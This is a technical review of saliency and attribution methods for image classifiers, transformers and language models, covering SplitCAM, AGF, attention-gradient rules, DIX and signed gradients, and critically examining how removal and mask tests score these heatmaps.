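SplitCAM scores 0.938 in the pointing game, which means it locates the object in about 531 of the 566 images. Guided backpropagation, the best baseline, does so in 502. The choice of test images can't explain a gap this large. But the same SplitCAM map scores 1.590 on pixel flipping, practically the same as a random map, so it locates the object very reliably but shows almost nothing about which pixels the network's score depends on. LayerCAM does best on pixel flipping, and SplitCAM at layer 14 is not far behind.

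The 0.938 is also weak evidence about the signs, because Zimmermann and Loho computed it from the absolute value of the map, where a strong negative value on the object counts as a hit. They also replaced the exact split of the max-pooling layers with a simpler "winner-takes-all" rule, which copies both streams from the position where u − v is largest. This rule loses monotonicity and convexity, the two properties that motivated the method. The exact split does almost as well at this setting, with 0.935.

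The choice of forward remedy matters more. The score is 0.938 with scaling, 0.797 with shifting, and 0.863 with neither. All three versions represent the same network and differ only in how much u and v have in common. The second form of SplitCAM uses ordinary activations, and its score at layer 14 varies only between 0.827 and 0.849 across the three versions.

On ResNet18, SplitCAM improves only slightly on LayerCAM, scoring 0.972 against 0.971 in the pointing game and 0.673 against 0.664 in localisation. Its pixel flipping scores are well below those of guided backpropagation. SplitLRP scores only 0.587 in the pointing game, compared with 0.852 for ordinary relevance propagation.

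### The choice of α and of the layer

Zimmermann and Loho repeated the VGG16 tests with different values of α. These are the scores in the pointing game:

| Method, layer and pooling | α = 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SplitGrad, 26, winner-takes-all | 0.898 | 0.906 | 0.947 | 0.956 | 0.889 | 0.401 |
| SplitGrad, 26, exact | 0.898 | 0.906 | 0.947 | 0.910 | 0.283 | 0.641 |
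| SplitCAM, 26, winner-takes-all | 0.868 | 0.868 | 0.938 | 0.933 | 0.613 | 0.855 |
| SplitCAM, 26, exact | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.935 | 0.647 | 0.825 | 0.860 |
| SplitCAM, 14, winner-takes-all | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.827 | 0.788 | 0.781 | 0.770 |

At layer 26, some influence from the inactive units clearly helps. Zimmermann and Loho call the range from 0.35 to 0.4 the sweet spot, but even within it, moving α from 0.4 to 0.35 with exact pooling worsens SplitCAM's score by 0.288. The range may be narrow because the image-independent sum shrinks to (1 − 2α)ᵏ of its full size after k layers. After ten layers, about one ten-millionth remains at α = 0.4 and one ten-thousandth at α = 0.3, which is 1,024 times as much.

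SplitGrad at α = 0.5 is the ordinary gradient, averaged over the channels and made positive. At layer 26 it scores 0.898, higher than every baseline. So part of the lead over guided backpropagation comes from the choice of layer and the absolute value, and the split accounts for the rise from 0.898 to 0.947. At α = 0 SplitGrad is very stable, with a maximum sensitivity of 0.028, but with winner-takes-all pooling it locates the object less often than a random map does.

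The layer numbers also count ReLU and pooling steps, so layers 12 and 14 are neighbouring convolutional layers. Moving from layer 12 to 14 lowers SplitCAM's pointing score from 0.912 to 0.836 and raises its pixel-flipping score from 1.794 to 2.404. Nearly every method did best on pixel flipping at layer 14, so this pattern seems to come more from VGG16 than from the split.

Zimmermann and Loho used 50 images to choose among all these options, including whether to take absolute values. With 50 images, each one changes the pointing score by 0.02, and a method with a true score of 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.04, so the scores can't reliably separate settings as close as 0.912 and 0.938. The selection did not use the 566 test images, so it doesn't inflate the test scores, but the winning settings might well change with another 50 images. Selecting settings this way also favours methods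 that have many of them. Zimmermann and Loho tuned the layers for guided backpropagation and LayerCAM in the same way, but ran integrated gradients and DeepLIFT only at the input with default settings.

### Networks trained as a difference

Zimmermann and Loho also trained networks on the handwritten digits of MNIST as differences from the start, using either two monotone networks or two convex ones. In another variant, h receives the inverted image 1 − x, in which the empty background is bright and the strokes are dark.

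Accuracy stayed high. Over ten training runs of a fully connected network, median accuracy was 98.39 per cent for an unrestricted model and 98.56 per cent for a difference of convex networks. For a convolutional network, the medians were 99.19 and 97.94 per cent. A difference of two unrestricted convolutional networks also reached 97.94 per cent, so the drop in accuracy seems to come from using two networks rather than from restricting their weights.

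With the inverted input, the streams took on separate roles. For a handwritten 3, the gradient of g followed the strokes, most closely when the class being explained was "3". For the classes "6", "8" and "9", the gradient of h was dense in the gaps between the arches of the 3, where extra strokes would turn it into one of those digits. Zimmermann and Loho draw the gradient of g in red and the gradient of h in blue.

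Here red and blue distinguish features that are present from features that are missing, so blue does not mean that a pixel counts against the class. The score is g(x) − h(1 − x), and brightening a pixel darkens it in the inverted image. Where h has a positive gradient, this lowers h and raises the score. If both streams are monotone, brightening a pixel cannot lower any class's score, and the network tells digits apart only by how much each score rises.

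These pictures show small networks on simple images and come with no measurement of how often the roles separate. Zimmermann and Loho could not establish the same separation in the split versions of VGG16 and ResNet18.

### Extending the split to transformers

Transformers multiply activations together in their attention layers, which a ReLU network never does. A product can still be split:

(u₁ − v₁)(u₂ − v₂) = (u₁u₂ + v₁v₂) − (u₁v₂ + v₁u₂).

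Zimmermann and Loho use this idea to construct a split for networks that contain multiplication. Both brackets are monotone as long as the values are positive. In the proof, they also treat the brackets as convex, which is a mistake, since u₁u₂ is 0 at (2, 0) and at (0, 2) but 1 halfway between them. Convex splits of a product exist, for example xy = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)². *Successive convex optimization for transformer encoder model predictive control* (2026) uses a split into convex quadratics for attention, together with convex bounds on the softmax, to control machines rather than to explain predictions. Nobody has yet reported applying SplitCAM or SplitLRP to a transformer, and Zimmermann and Loho leave that to future work.

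A follow-up, *Playing the network backward* (Zimmermann, Berend and colleagues, 2026), instead describes attribution as a game between two players who trace paths from the class score down to the image. A negative weight passes the turn to the opponent, so the sign of a path depends on whether it contains an even or odd number of negative weights. In the version that reproduces the ordinary gradient, paths stop at inactive units, which removes those units' contribution.

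For transformers, Zimmermann and colleagues hold the attention weights fixed and use a version of the game that reproduces the αβ relevance rule. On ViT-B/16, an image transformer, the best setting in *Playing the Network Backward* placed 0.711 of the attribution inside the object outlines, against 0.644 for the best existing methods. The plain αβ rule scored 0.509, so the gain came from extra settings that concentrate relevance on the strongest paths. Existing relevance rules remained better on pixel flipping. They again tuned on 50 images, trying 2,021 settings across all methods. When they applied their chosen settings to a second set of photographs, their method still scored higher, 0.459 against 0.413, even though they had retuned the baselines for the new images.

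## Keeping or dropping negative gradients in transformers

A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as pieces of words or 16-by-16-pixel patches of an image. Each attention layer has several heads, and each head computes an attention map, a table of how much information every token takes from every other token. Each row of the table adds up to one. In image classifiers such as ViT-Base, an extra classification token gathers information from the patches, and the network computes the class scores from that token. Attention weights are never negative, so they can't show evidence against a class. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) cautions that attention weights do not always reflect the importance of features.

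An early method, attention rollout, averages each layer's attention maps over heads and adds the identity matrix to account for skip connections, which carry each token past the attention layer unchanged. It then multiplies the resulting matrices across layers. The final map is the same whichever class the user asks about.

### From relevance to attention

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) adapted relevance propagation from convolutional networks to transformers in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*. Like AGF, which Gur and Wolf had developed earlier, their method combines relevance with gradients at every layer.

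Skip connections add two branches that can nearly cancel, which makes the plain relevance rule unstable. If the branches contribute 1,000 and −999 to a unit with relevance 1, the rule assigns them +1,000 and −999. Chefer and colleagues rescale each branch's total, here to about +0.5. This keeps the numbers small and preserves their sum, but the branch that lowered the result now has positive relevance. They apply the same rescaling where the network multiplies two sets of activations, because the plain rule would give each set the full relevance and double the total.

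At each attention layer, the method multiplies the relevance of every attention weight by its gradient, keeps only the positive products and averages them over heads. Like rollout, it then adds the identity matrix to each layer's result and multiplies the resulting matrices across layers. The classification token's row of the final matrix gives one value per patch.

The gradient makes the map specific to a class. In the negative perturbation test, ordinary relevance propagation scored 43.49 for both the predicted class and the true class, while the new method scored 54.16 for the predicted class and 55.04 for the true class.

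Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, replaced the relevance with the attention weight itself. If A is one head's attention map and ∇A its gradient for the chosen class, each layer contributes

mean over heads of (∇A · A)⁺.

Here the sign comes entirely from the gradient, because A is never negative. In the 2020 rule, relevance could also be negative, so a negative relevance times a negative gradient would count as support.

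The simpler rule scored 54.61 for the predicted class, slightly above the older rule's 54.16. Chefer and colleagues concluded that propagating relevance is unnecessary.

### Dropping negatives before or after averaging

The 2020 formula can be read as dropping negative values either before or after averaging over heads. The 2021 paper specifies dropping them first. The order matters even with two heads and two patches:

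| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1, attention × gradient | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 |
| Head 2, attention × gradient | 0.5 × (−2) = −1.0 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 |
| Drop negatives, then average | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Average, then drop negatives | 0 | 0.2 |
| Average with signs kept | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Average of absolute values | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Dropping negatives before averaging over heads makes patch 1 the strongest support for the class and hides the larger opposing effect in head 2. Averaging first removes patch 1 from the map. LayerCAM and AGF's M differ in the same way, but over channels instead of heads.

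Zero is also a weak threshold for the gradients of attention weights, because the weights in each row sum to one. One weight can rise only if another falls, but each gradient is computed as if its weight could change alone. In head 1, both gradients are 1, so both patches count as support, even though moving a little attention from one to the other would not change the score.

The network could even make the same predictions with gradients of different signs. A head outputs an attention-weighted average of vectors called values, one per token. Adding the same vector to all the values and correcting for it in the layer's bias leaves every prediction unchanged. But it shifts all the gradients for a row of attention weights by the same amount, so the two gradients of 1 could be −1 instead.

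### Deep Integrated Explanations

The rules above take gradients only at the actual input. Barkan, Elisha and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Integrated Explanations*, average over a path instead, as integrated gradients does, but inside the network. Their method, DIX, also multiplies each gradient by the activation at that point on the path. For a convolutional layer with activations x and baseline z, it computes

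(x − z) · path average of (activation × gradient).

The baseline for each channel is its lowest activation. DIX averages the result over channels, enlarges it to the image's size, and averages the maps from the last two or three layers. In a transformer, the path runs from zero attention to the actual attention maps. At each of ten steps, DIX multiplies attention by its gradient and applies rollout.

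The extra multiplication can change the sign of the attribution. In the earlier example, the score rises from 0 to 2 and then falls to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1. If the input is an activation with a baseline of 0 and the score changes linearly in each half, the gradient is +4 in the first half and −2 in the second. Integrated gradients gives +1, the overall rise in the score. DIX gives −0.25 because it puts more weight on the second half, where the activation is larger. A positive value therefore no longer means that the activation raised the score relative to the baseline.

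It can also strengthen saliency bias. In the earlier picture of a dog and a cat, the ordinary products for "cat" were 1.0 on the dog and 0.8 on the cat. DIX multiplies by the activation twice, so if the gradients stay constant along a path from zero, its values are 5 on the dog and 0.4 on the cat. Barkan and colleagues' removal tests would not reveal this, because they tested only explanations of the predicted class.

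On those tests, DIX did better than both earlier methods. The table gives results for ViT-Base on ImageNet, with pixel accuracy measured against object outlines.

| Method | Lowest-ranked pixels removed first (higher is better) | Highest-ranked removed first (lower is better) | Pixel accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients on the image | 40.94 | 22.43 | – |
| Relevance × gradient | 54.16 | 17.03 | 79.70 |
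| Attention × gradient | 54.61 | 17.32 | 76.30 |
| DIX, last layer only | 55.98 | 15.49 | – |
| DIX, three layers, gradients only | 55.78 | 15.81 | – |
| DIX, three layers | 56.94 | 14.85 | 81.02 |

Using the last layer alone gives more than half of the improvement over the attention rule. Leaving out relevance propagation hardly affected the removal tests, but it lowered pixel accuracy on object outlines by 3.4 points, which weakens the case against using it.

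### Positive, absolute and signed gradients

In *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, Cui, Fan and Chen (2026) asked why most methods since 2021 had kept only positive gradients. They used the attention rule with three versions of the gradient: its positive part, its absolute value, and its full signed value.

When Cui and colleagues used absolute gradients, the maps covered the recognisable objects and left out the background, but looked much the same whichever class they chose. One would expect this in a picture of a cat and a dog if the cat raises the "cat" score and the dog lowers it, since both effects are large.

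Signed gradients worked well on images with two objects. The chosen object came out red and the other blue, while the positive-only rule often gave some support to the wrong object. But on images with a single object, the signed maps were patchy and sometimes favoured the background.

Cui and colleagues explain both results with what they call attention transfer. The quickest way to lower the "zebra" score in a picture of a zebra and an elephant is to move attention from the zebra to the elephant, so the gradients have opposite signs on the two animals. When the picture shows only one animal, all 1,000 classes depend on the same region. The other 999 classes pull attention in different directions, and the combined direction is hard to interpret.

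To illustrate this, they treated the attention maps as adjustable parameters and repeatedly changed them to lower the zebra score. The positive area gradually moved to the elephant. But the explanation for single-object images does not follow from the formula, because the gradient of one class score contains no other class's score. Other classes could influence it only through what the network learned in training. The patches of a single object may instead have similar gradients, so that a small shift common to the whole row decides their signs.

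Multiplying signed maps across layers can also turn negative evidence into positive evidence, a problem Cui and colleagues do not discuss. Suppose information from a dog patch passes through a second patch to the classification token and lowers the "cat" score. The attention–gradient product is negative at both steps, say −0.2 and −0.3, because each gradient already measures the effect on the final score. Multiplying the two gives +0.06, so the route is wrongly counted as support for "cat". The positive-only rule avoids this error by setting both steps to zero. With products this small, the direct negative terms usually outweigh the error, but larger products could reverse the sign of a patch's attribution.

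Cui and colleagues repaired the single-object maps by adding a contrasting class. When they placed a picture of a zebra beside the original photograph, the signed map covered the whole original object. However, this changes what the map explains, because it now separates the object from a zebra that was not in the original photograph.

They also contrasted two classes within one object, by taking the gradient of

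(score 1 − score 2) / score 1.

For an image of a snail, this showed which parts favoured "snail" over "conch" or "slug". Dividing one class's score by the other's changes how much weight each class's gradient gets. With scores of 10 and 5, the second class's gradient gets twice the weight of the first's. If the second score were negative and the first positive, features that raise the first score would count against the first class. A plain difference, which they mention as an alternative, avoids both effects and also cancels any term the two scores share.

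In one case, the contrast exposed an error in the training data. ViT classified a photograph labelled "kite" as a bald eagle, yet the map marked the bird's white head as evidence for "kite". Cui and colleagues then found many bald eagles among the training images labelled "kite".

Most of this evidence consists of example pictures, including the evidence for the loss of class with absolute gradients, the failure on single objects, the movement of attention and the comparison of details. The only quantitative test used 5,000 ImageNet photographs, each joined to a picture of a zebra, and compared signed gradients only with the positive-only rule. The two did about equally well when the highest-ranked patches were removed first. When the lowest-ranked patches were removed first, signed gradients did clearly better, and recognition of the original object initially improved because the zebra disappeared.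 The test therefore supports signed gradients where a rival object is present, but it did not include ordinary single-object photographs.

### Signed scores inside language models

Researchers who study language models use similar products to find which internal components produce an answer. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on 12 combinations of model and task, using four models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. The components were attention heads and MLP blocks (the layers that process each token separately).

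Each test pairs two prompts with different answers. The score to explain is the margin, which is the first answer's score minus the second's. Input times gradient multiplies the change in a component's activation between the prompts by the gradient of the margin. A positive value suggests that the component's activation on the first prompt increases the margin.

Arora and colleagues keep the highest-ranked components and give the others the activations they had on the second prompt. They measure the remaining margin as a share of the full model's, averaged over sets of different sizes. A random ranking scores about 0.25. They also measure the share of prompts on which the first answer still beats the second, giving more weight to small sets.

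| Method | Margin kept | Answer kept |
|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 |

Input times gradient is not much better than chance on the first measure. Averaging along a path helps a great deal with enough steps. Going from 5 to 10 steps raised the average from 0.82 to 1.30, and going to 30 brought no further gain. The weaker gradient methods disagreed with Matryoshka attribution mainly about MLP blocks rather than attention heads.

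Values above 1 are evidence of cancellation, because they mean that some subsets of components produce a wider margin than the whole model, so the remaining components must jointly narrow it in their normal state. For example, if three components contribute +6, −4 and +1, the full margin is 3. Keeping only the two positive components gives 7, or 2.3 times the full margin. Keeping the two largest by absolute value, +6 and −4, gives 2, or 0.67 times the full margin.

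Matryoshka attribution is far ahead on the margin but only 0.01 ahead of integrated gradients on keeping the answer. So its advantage seems to come more from leaving out opposing components than from finding smaller sets that still give the right answer.

Cancellation may be stronger inside the blocks. On one subject–verb agreement task in Llama, Matryoshka attribution kept 1.51 times the margin when it ranked heads and whole blocks, and 7.66 times when it ranked individual MLP neurons. With integrated gradients, the figure rose from 1.25 to 1.94. A block can contain neurons with opposing effects, and ranking them separately allows only the helpful ones to be kept. The comparison isn't exact, because the neuron ranking excludes attention heads.

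AttnLRP, a 2024 relevance method for transformers, addresses a different source of error. When attention multiplies two activations, input times gradient credits each one with the full effect of their product. AttnLRP halves the gradient to each factor so that they share the effect equally, as they do under integrated gradients with a zero baseline. At smooth nonlinear units, it replaces the slope with f(z)/z, as ε-LRP does.

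The halving appears to matter. Arora and colleagues also tested a version that kept AttnLRP's other changes but used ordinary gradients through attention, and it scored only 0.85 on the margin. RelP, a 2025 method that treats attention weights as constants, scored 0.72.

Matryoshka attribution learns its scores by gradient descent. At each training step it picks a random number of components to keep, partly replaces the activations of lower-scoring ones, and adjusts the scores to preserve the model's answer. Only the order of the scores matters, because adding the same amount to all of them changes nothing. Under plain gradient descent the scores always sum to zero, so a negative score means only that a component scored below average, and it may still support the answer.

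## How signed explanations are tested

Many heatmap tests, including removal tests, depend only on the order of the values, as Matryoshka attribution's scores do. An explanation can do well on these tests even if its zero is in the wrong place. Mask tests often use the sign, but only to separate the object from the background.

### Removing pixels in order

*Learn to Rank* (2026) uses two tests that remove image regions in ranked order and track the network's accuracy over a set of images. Negative perturbation, the test used for AGF, removes the lowest-ranked regions first, so a larger area under the accuracy curve is better. Positive perturbation removes the highest-ranked regions first, so a smaller area is better. Deletion and insertion instead track the network's confidence in one class. Deletion removes the top-ranked pixels, and insertion adds them to a blank or blurred picture.

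Negative perturbation, which removes the lowest-ranked parts of an image first, tests the same images as insertion. For example, removing the lowest-ranked 70 per cent of an image leaves the same image as inserting the top 30 per cent. *READ* (2026), which introduces an attribution method for video, omits negative perturbation for this reason.

The sign affects these tests only by changing how the inputs are ranked. For example, the three inputs in the earlier linear score contribute +6, −4 and +1, and a test removes them one at a time.

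| Ranking and order | Score after 0, 1, 2 and 3 removals | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Signed, highest first | 3, −3, −4, 0 | −1 |
| Signed, lowest first | 3, 7, 6, 0 | 4 |
| Absolute value, largest first | 3, −3, 1, 0 | 0.25 |
| Absolute value, smallest first | 3, 2, 6, 0 | 2.75 |

The gap between the two orders is 5 for the signed ranking and 2.5 for the ranking by absolute value, so the test can detect that the −4 opposes the class. But adding 10 to all three attributions would make every sign positive without changing the order or the result. The test therefore can't confirm where support ends and opposition begins, only that one input supports the class more than another.

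Some researchers remove the sign before testing. *MambaLIFT* (2026), which explains the image network VMamba, ranks pixels by the absolute value of their attribution, so strong counter-evidence counts as highly relevant. This is reasonable for finding the pixels that matter, but the result provides no evidence about whether those pixels support or oppose the prediction.

Measuring accuracy instead of the class score also hides some effects of sign. In the second row of the table, removing the −4 raises the score from 3 to 7, but accuracy can't rise if the network already classified the image correctly.

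### AGF's removal scores from 2020

In December 2020, Gur and colleagues published the following areas for negative perturbation. They ran the test on VGG-19 twice, first with explanations of the predicted class and then with explanations of the true class.

| Method | Predicted class | True class |
|---|---|---|
| AGF | 38.9 | 40.0 |
| RAP | 38.7 | 38.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 37.8 | 39.4 |
| FullGrad | 32.1 | 32.4 |
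| SGLRP | 29.9 | 32.4 |
| CLRP | 29.8 | 31.6 |
| LRP | 26.8 | 26.8 |
| αβ rule | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| SmoothGrad | 12.0 | 12.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 10.4 | 10.5 |

AGF came first in both columns, but only by 0.2 points over RAP and 0.6 over Grad-CAM. Gur and colleagues give no error bars. If we treat each area as an average accuracy, its standard error over 50,000 images is at most about 0.2 points. Testing all methods on the same images can make the error in their differences smaller, so the order may well be right for this network. But a lead of 0.2 points could easily disappear with another network or another way of blanking out pixels.

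The gap to integrated gradients is far larger, and much of it may come from the texture of the maps. A smooth map ranks whole regions low, so the test first removes large blocks of background and leaves the object intact. A speckled map has low values everywhere, so the test soon removes pixels from the object, which can change the prediction even if the map is right on average about which regions matter. If the test keeps the signs, integrated gradients is at a further disadvantage, because its most negative pixels, which the test removes first, often lie on the object.

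Grad-CAM's results at other layers fit the idea that smoother maps score higher. Its score for the predicted class fell from 37.8 to 29.9 when Gur and colleagues took the map from a layer four closer to the image, and to 16.0 when they took it from a layer eight closer. The maps are finer at those layers, but the features there also carry less information about the class, so the loss of smoothness may not explain the whole drop.

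*Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) reports a similar tendency for insertion, which tests the same pictures as negative perturbation. A gradient baseline had the largest insertion gains on both datasets, while a method that blanks out regions and measures the effect did best on deletion. The paper notes that insertion tends to favour broader maps, and it does not rank methods by insertion alone.

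Texture has the opposite effect when the top-ranked pixels are erased first, because scattered deletions disrupt a network much as noise does. Nam and Lee erased the top 4,000 pixels from a photograph of a guenon, a kind of monkey. The pixels chosen by RAP and by their own method were concentrated in the middle of the face, and VGG-16 still classified the image correctly without them. Erasing the scattered pixels chosen by ordinary relevance propagation changed the prediction to "stingray", and erasing random pixels changed it to "shower cap". The random map would therefore have scored very well on this test.

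Recent papers, including *Learn to Rank*, *READ* and *MambaLIFT*, often subtract one area from the other. A speckled map gains from one order and loses from the other, so subtracting partly offsets the two effects, though the gain and the loss may not be equal.

### The replacement value

Every removal test needs a replacement for the missing pixels, and the choice of replacement can reverse the sign of the measured effect, just as the choice of baseline can reverse the sign of an integrated gradients attribution. In the earlier example of a dark pixel, replacing it with black lowers the class score and replacing it with white raises it. A fair test of signs would therefore use the same reference for the explanation and the replacement.

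Tests often replace pixels with an average colour. Zimmermann and Loho, for example, replaced 112 pixels at a time with the image's mean when they tested SplitCAM. Such a test doesn't change a pixel that already has the average colour, however much the network depends on it.

*Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) cites several studies in which changing the patch size or the method of hiding pixels significantly altered the results. *MambaLIFT* took a sensible precaution by choosing mean-colour replacement in advance as its main test on 1,000 images, then repeating the test with blurred pixels and the same maps.

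A harder problem is that the altered pictures are unlike anything in the training data. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) illustrates this by deleting randomly chosen pixels, blurring them or filling them with the mean of each colour channel. All three treatments could make an image so unlike ordinary photographs that the predictions of both a ResNet and a vision transformer no longer matched its content. When the class score falls in such a test, the removed pixels may have been important, or the network may have failed because the picture was unfamiliar.

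### Repairs to removal tests

One fix is to retrain the network on the altered images. In ROAR (remove and retrain), researchers mask the top-ranked pixels in the data, train a new network and compare its accuracy with that of a network trained on randomly masked images. In KAR (keep and retrain), they keep only the top-ranked pixels, and the new network should still be able to learn from them. Sarpong and Commey consider retraining one of the more defensible criteria because it controls for the change in the data, but every point on the curve requires a full training run.

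Retraining also changes what the test measures. If a network recognises cats by their ears and someone masks the ears, a new network may learn to use the whiskers instead and stay accurate, even though the explanation of the original network was right. ROAR also cannot confirm that an attribution has the correct sign. A long muzzle lowers the score for "cat", but masking muzzles still removes information that helps separate cats from dogs, so a ranking that puts counter-evidence near the top can do very well.

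Another repair is to fill the gap realistically with an image generator. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) removes objects from scenes this way to compare how people and vision-language models describe the scenes, and identifies two problems. The generator's biases affect what it puts in the gap, so they may account for part of the measured change. The generator may also alter the picture outside the gap. When the paper repeated its analysis with a very different generator, the difference between people and models remained. Removal tests for heatmaps could also be repeated with a very different generator.

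*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric* supports its metric with a user study, in which the metric's ranking of explanation methods matched people's preferences much better than rankings from earlier metrics. This is weaker evidence for signed explanations than it may seem, because people tend to prefer maps that cover the object. If a classifier recognizes wolves by the snow around them, a correct map would highlight the snow rather than the wolf.

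*Evaluate with the Inverse* compares each map's score with the score of its inverse, the same map with its ranking reversed. In a removal test, both maps use the same patch size and replacement value and are equally smooth or speckled, so these factors affect both scores. The inverse is therefore a better control than a random map, which is usually much more speckled than the explanation. Reversing the ranking also swaps supporting and opposing regions, but the comparison cannot show where the zero between them belongs.

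*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that insertion and deletion don't check how the network reaches its answer. A partly masked picture can receive a high class score through a different internal route from the one the network used for the original, so even a realistic picture with the right score may not be enough. To examine this, the paper optimises maps directly for the insertion curve and then looks at the hidden layers.

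Some research now optimises explanations directly for the test. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, divide an image into 64 regions and search for the ones that best preserve the model's answer. A greedy search, which adds the most helpful region at each step, needs about 2,000 runs of the network and can miss regions that help only in combination. Their method instead samples whole sets of regions and keeps refining the best. In one example, starting from such a set raised the insertion score from 0.772 to 0.889.

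A high insertion score is not independent evidence if the method searched for that score. The researchers also report that masks from their method corrected 94 and 96 per cent of selected answers in which two vision-language models had wrongly identified objects as present. This supports using the masks to correct such errors, but it does not address the question of sign, because a mask of selected regions has no negative part.

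Some measures are also easy to satisfy without explaining anything. Average drop measures how far the class score falls when only the highlighted part of the picture is kept. A map that highlights almost everything leaves the picture almost unchanged, so the drop is close to zero. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, describes how a deliberately absurd map called Fake-CAM outperformed leading methods on existing measures. Later measures correctly give Fake-CAM a low score, but the review notes that they still depend on unnatural images. It also found that insertion, deletion and two other removal tests, including ROAR, ranked the same methods differently.

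*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) considers the existing measures too fragile to give trustworthy rankings of attribution methods. This judgment is fair for gaps of a few tenths of a point, such as the one between AGF and RAP, but it seems too strong for large gaps that persist across several replacement values and both orders of removal.

### Comparing a map with an outline

Mask tests do not require altering the images. Gur and colleagues ran them on ImageNet-Segmentation, which has outlines for 4,276 photographs, and on PASCAL VOC 2012. For the latter, they first trained a classifier to recognise several objects in one picture. The table gives pixel accuracy and mean average precision (mAP) as percentages.

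| Method | Cut | ImageNet, accuracy | ImageNet, mAP | VOC, accuracy | VOC, mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGF | Zero | 79.9 | 76.7 | 77.5 | 45.9 |
| RAP | Zero | 78.8 | 73.7 | 72.8 | 39.6 |
| αβ rule | Zero | 29.6 | 47.5 | 70.8 | 37.0 |
| FullGrad | Mean | 75.8 | 70.6 | 26.9 | 19.7 |
| Integrated gradients | Mean | 72.7 | 67.4 | 70.1 | 34.9 |
| Grad-CAM | Mean | 66.5 | 62.4 | 52.6 | 41.7 |

AGF leads on all four measures, by a wider margin than in the removal test. But signed maps are thresholded at zero and positive-only maps at the mean, and this difference can determine the result.

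Two maps that rank pixels identically can differ in accuracy if one is positive-only and cut at its mean, and the other is signed and cut at zero. For example, suppose a picture has ten pixels, four of them on the object. A positive-only map gives the object pixels 9, 1, 1 and 1 and the background pixels 0. The mean is 1.2, so only one object pixel is above the threshold and accuracy is 70 per cent, although the map ranks every object pixel above the background. Subtracting 0.5 from every value makes the map signed, which moves the threshold to zero and raises accuracy to 100 per cent.

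RAP and AGF perform a subtraction of this kind at every layer. Their zero point is in effect a built-in threshold, while Grad-CAM is thresholded at the mean. A built-in threshold helps a user who wants an outline without having to choose one, but it doesn't show that the method ranks pixels better. AGF also leads on mAP, which depends less on the threshold, so the threshold can't account for its whole advantage.

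The rule can also lower the scores of signed methods. If positive and negative values are scattered evenly over the picture, cutting at zero marks half the pixels at random, so accuracy is 50 per cent whatever the size of the object. Gur and colleagues cut gradient SHAP at zero, and it appears to be the unlabelled column in their results, with 49.9 per cent on ImageNet. Integrated gradients, its close relative, reached 72.7 per cent. Gur and colleagues list integrated gradients among the positive-only methods, although it naturally produces both signs, and they don't explain how they removed the negative values. Most of the gap between the two methods probably comes from this difference in treatment.

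Random signs cannot explain all the results, since the same unlabelled column shows only 9.3 per cent on VOC. The αβ rule's 29.6 per cent on ImageNet is also puzzling, because Nam and colleagues reported 73.0 per cent for it on VGG-16 with α = 2. The two teams used different networks and perhaps different settings, but their figures for RAP differ by less than half a point.

Pixel accuracy also needs a baseline. If objects fill a quarter of the picture on average, an explanation that marks no pixels scores 75 per cent. Gur and colleagues don't report this baseline.

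### AGF as a baseline in later work

In 2022, Nam and Lee compared their method with AGF in the first version of *Illuminating Salient Contributions in Neuron Activation With Attribution Equilibrium*. The first two measures below use ImageNet-Segmentation, and the others use PASCAL VOC 2007 with explanations of every labelled object.

| Measure | Network | AGF | Nam and Lee's method |
|---|---|---|---|
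| mAP (higher is better) | VGG | 0.598 | 0.549 |
| | ResNet | 0.622 | 0.559 |
| Outside–inside ratio (lower is better) | VGG | 0.678 | 0.456 |
| | ResNet | 0.767 | 0.490 |
| Highest pixel on the object | VGG-16 | 0.824 | 0.878 |
| | ResNet-50 | 0.645 | 0.897 |
| Share of pixels that are positive | VGG-16 | 0.279 | 0.125 |
| | ResNet-50 | 0.364 | 0.191 |

AGF separates the whole object from the background better, while Nam and Lee's method concentrates on a few telling parts, such as a face or a wheel. Nam and Lee doubt that every part of an object matters equally to the network, and say that segmentation is not their aim. The first two measures thus favour maps of different shapes, and the object's outline alone isn't enough to determine which shape is more faithful to the network.

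AGF does poorly on ResNet-50 when scored on the location of its highest value. It scores 0.645, compared with 0.771 for guided backpropagation and 0.903 for Grad-CAM. Gur and colleagues ran their main numerical comparisons on VGG-19, so this weakness did not appear in their results.

The outside–inside ratio in this comparison also differs from the one used to test RAP. Nam and Lee rescale every map to values between 0 and 1, then divide the average outside the object by the average inside. Rescaling removes the sign and can penalise correct negative values. For example, if a map gives the object 1 and three background pixels 0, the ratio is 0. If one of those background pixels is −1 instead, rescaling leaves the object at 1 but changes the background to 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the ratio rises to 0.33, which is a worse score.

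### When the network uses the background

The wolf classifier that relies on snow finds most of its evidence outside the animal's outline, so a faithful map scores worse on a mask test than a misleading one that covers only the animal. This failure is most serious when explanations would be most useful, because users can only discover that a network relies on the background if the method can highlight it.

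Cedro and Chlebus found a case where this may matter, in chest X-rays of collapsed lungs. Their networks distinguished patients with the condition from those without it fairly well, with an AUC between 0.77 and 0.87, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But only 1 to 3 per cent of the top-ranked pixels lay inside the region clinicians had marked. Random maps would do about as well, because the marked regions cover 1.4 per cent of the image on average.

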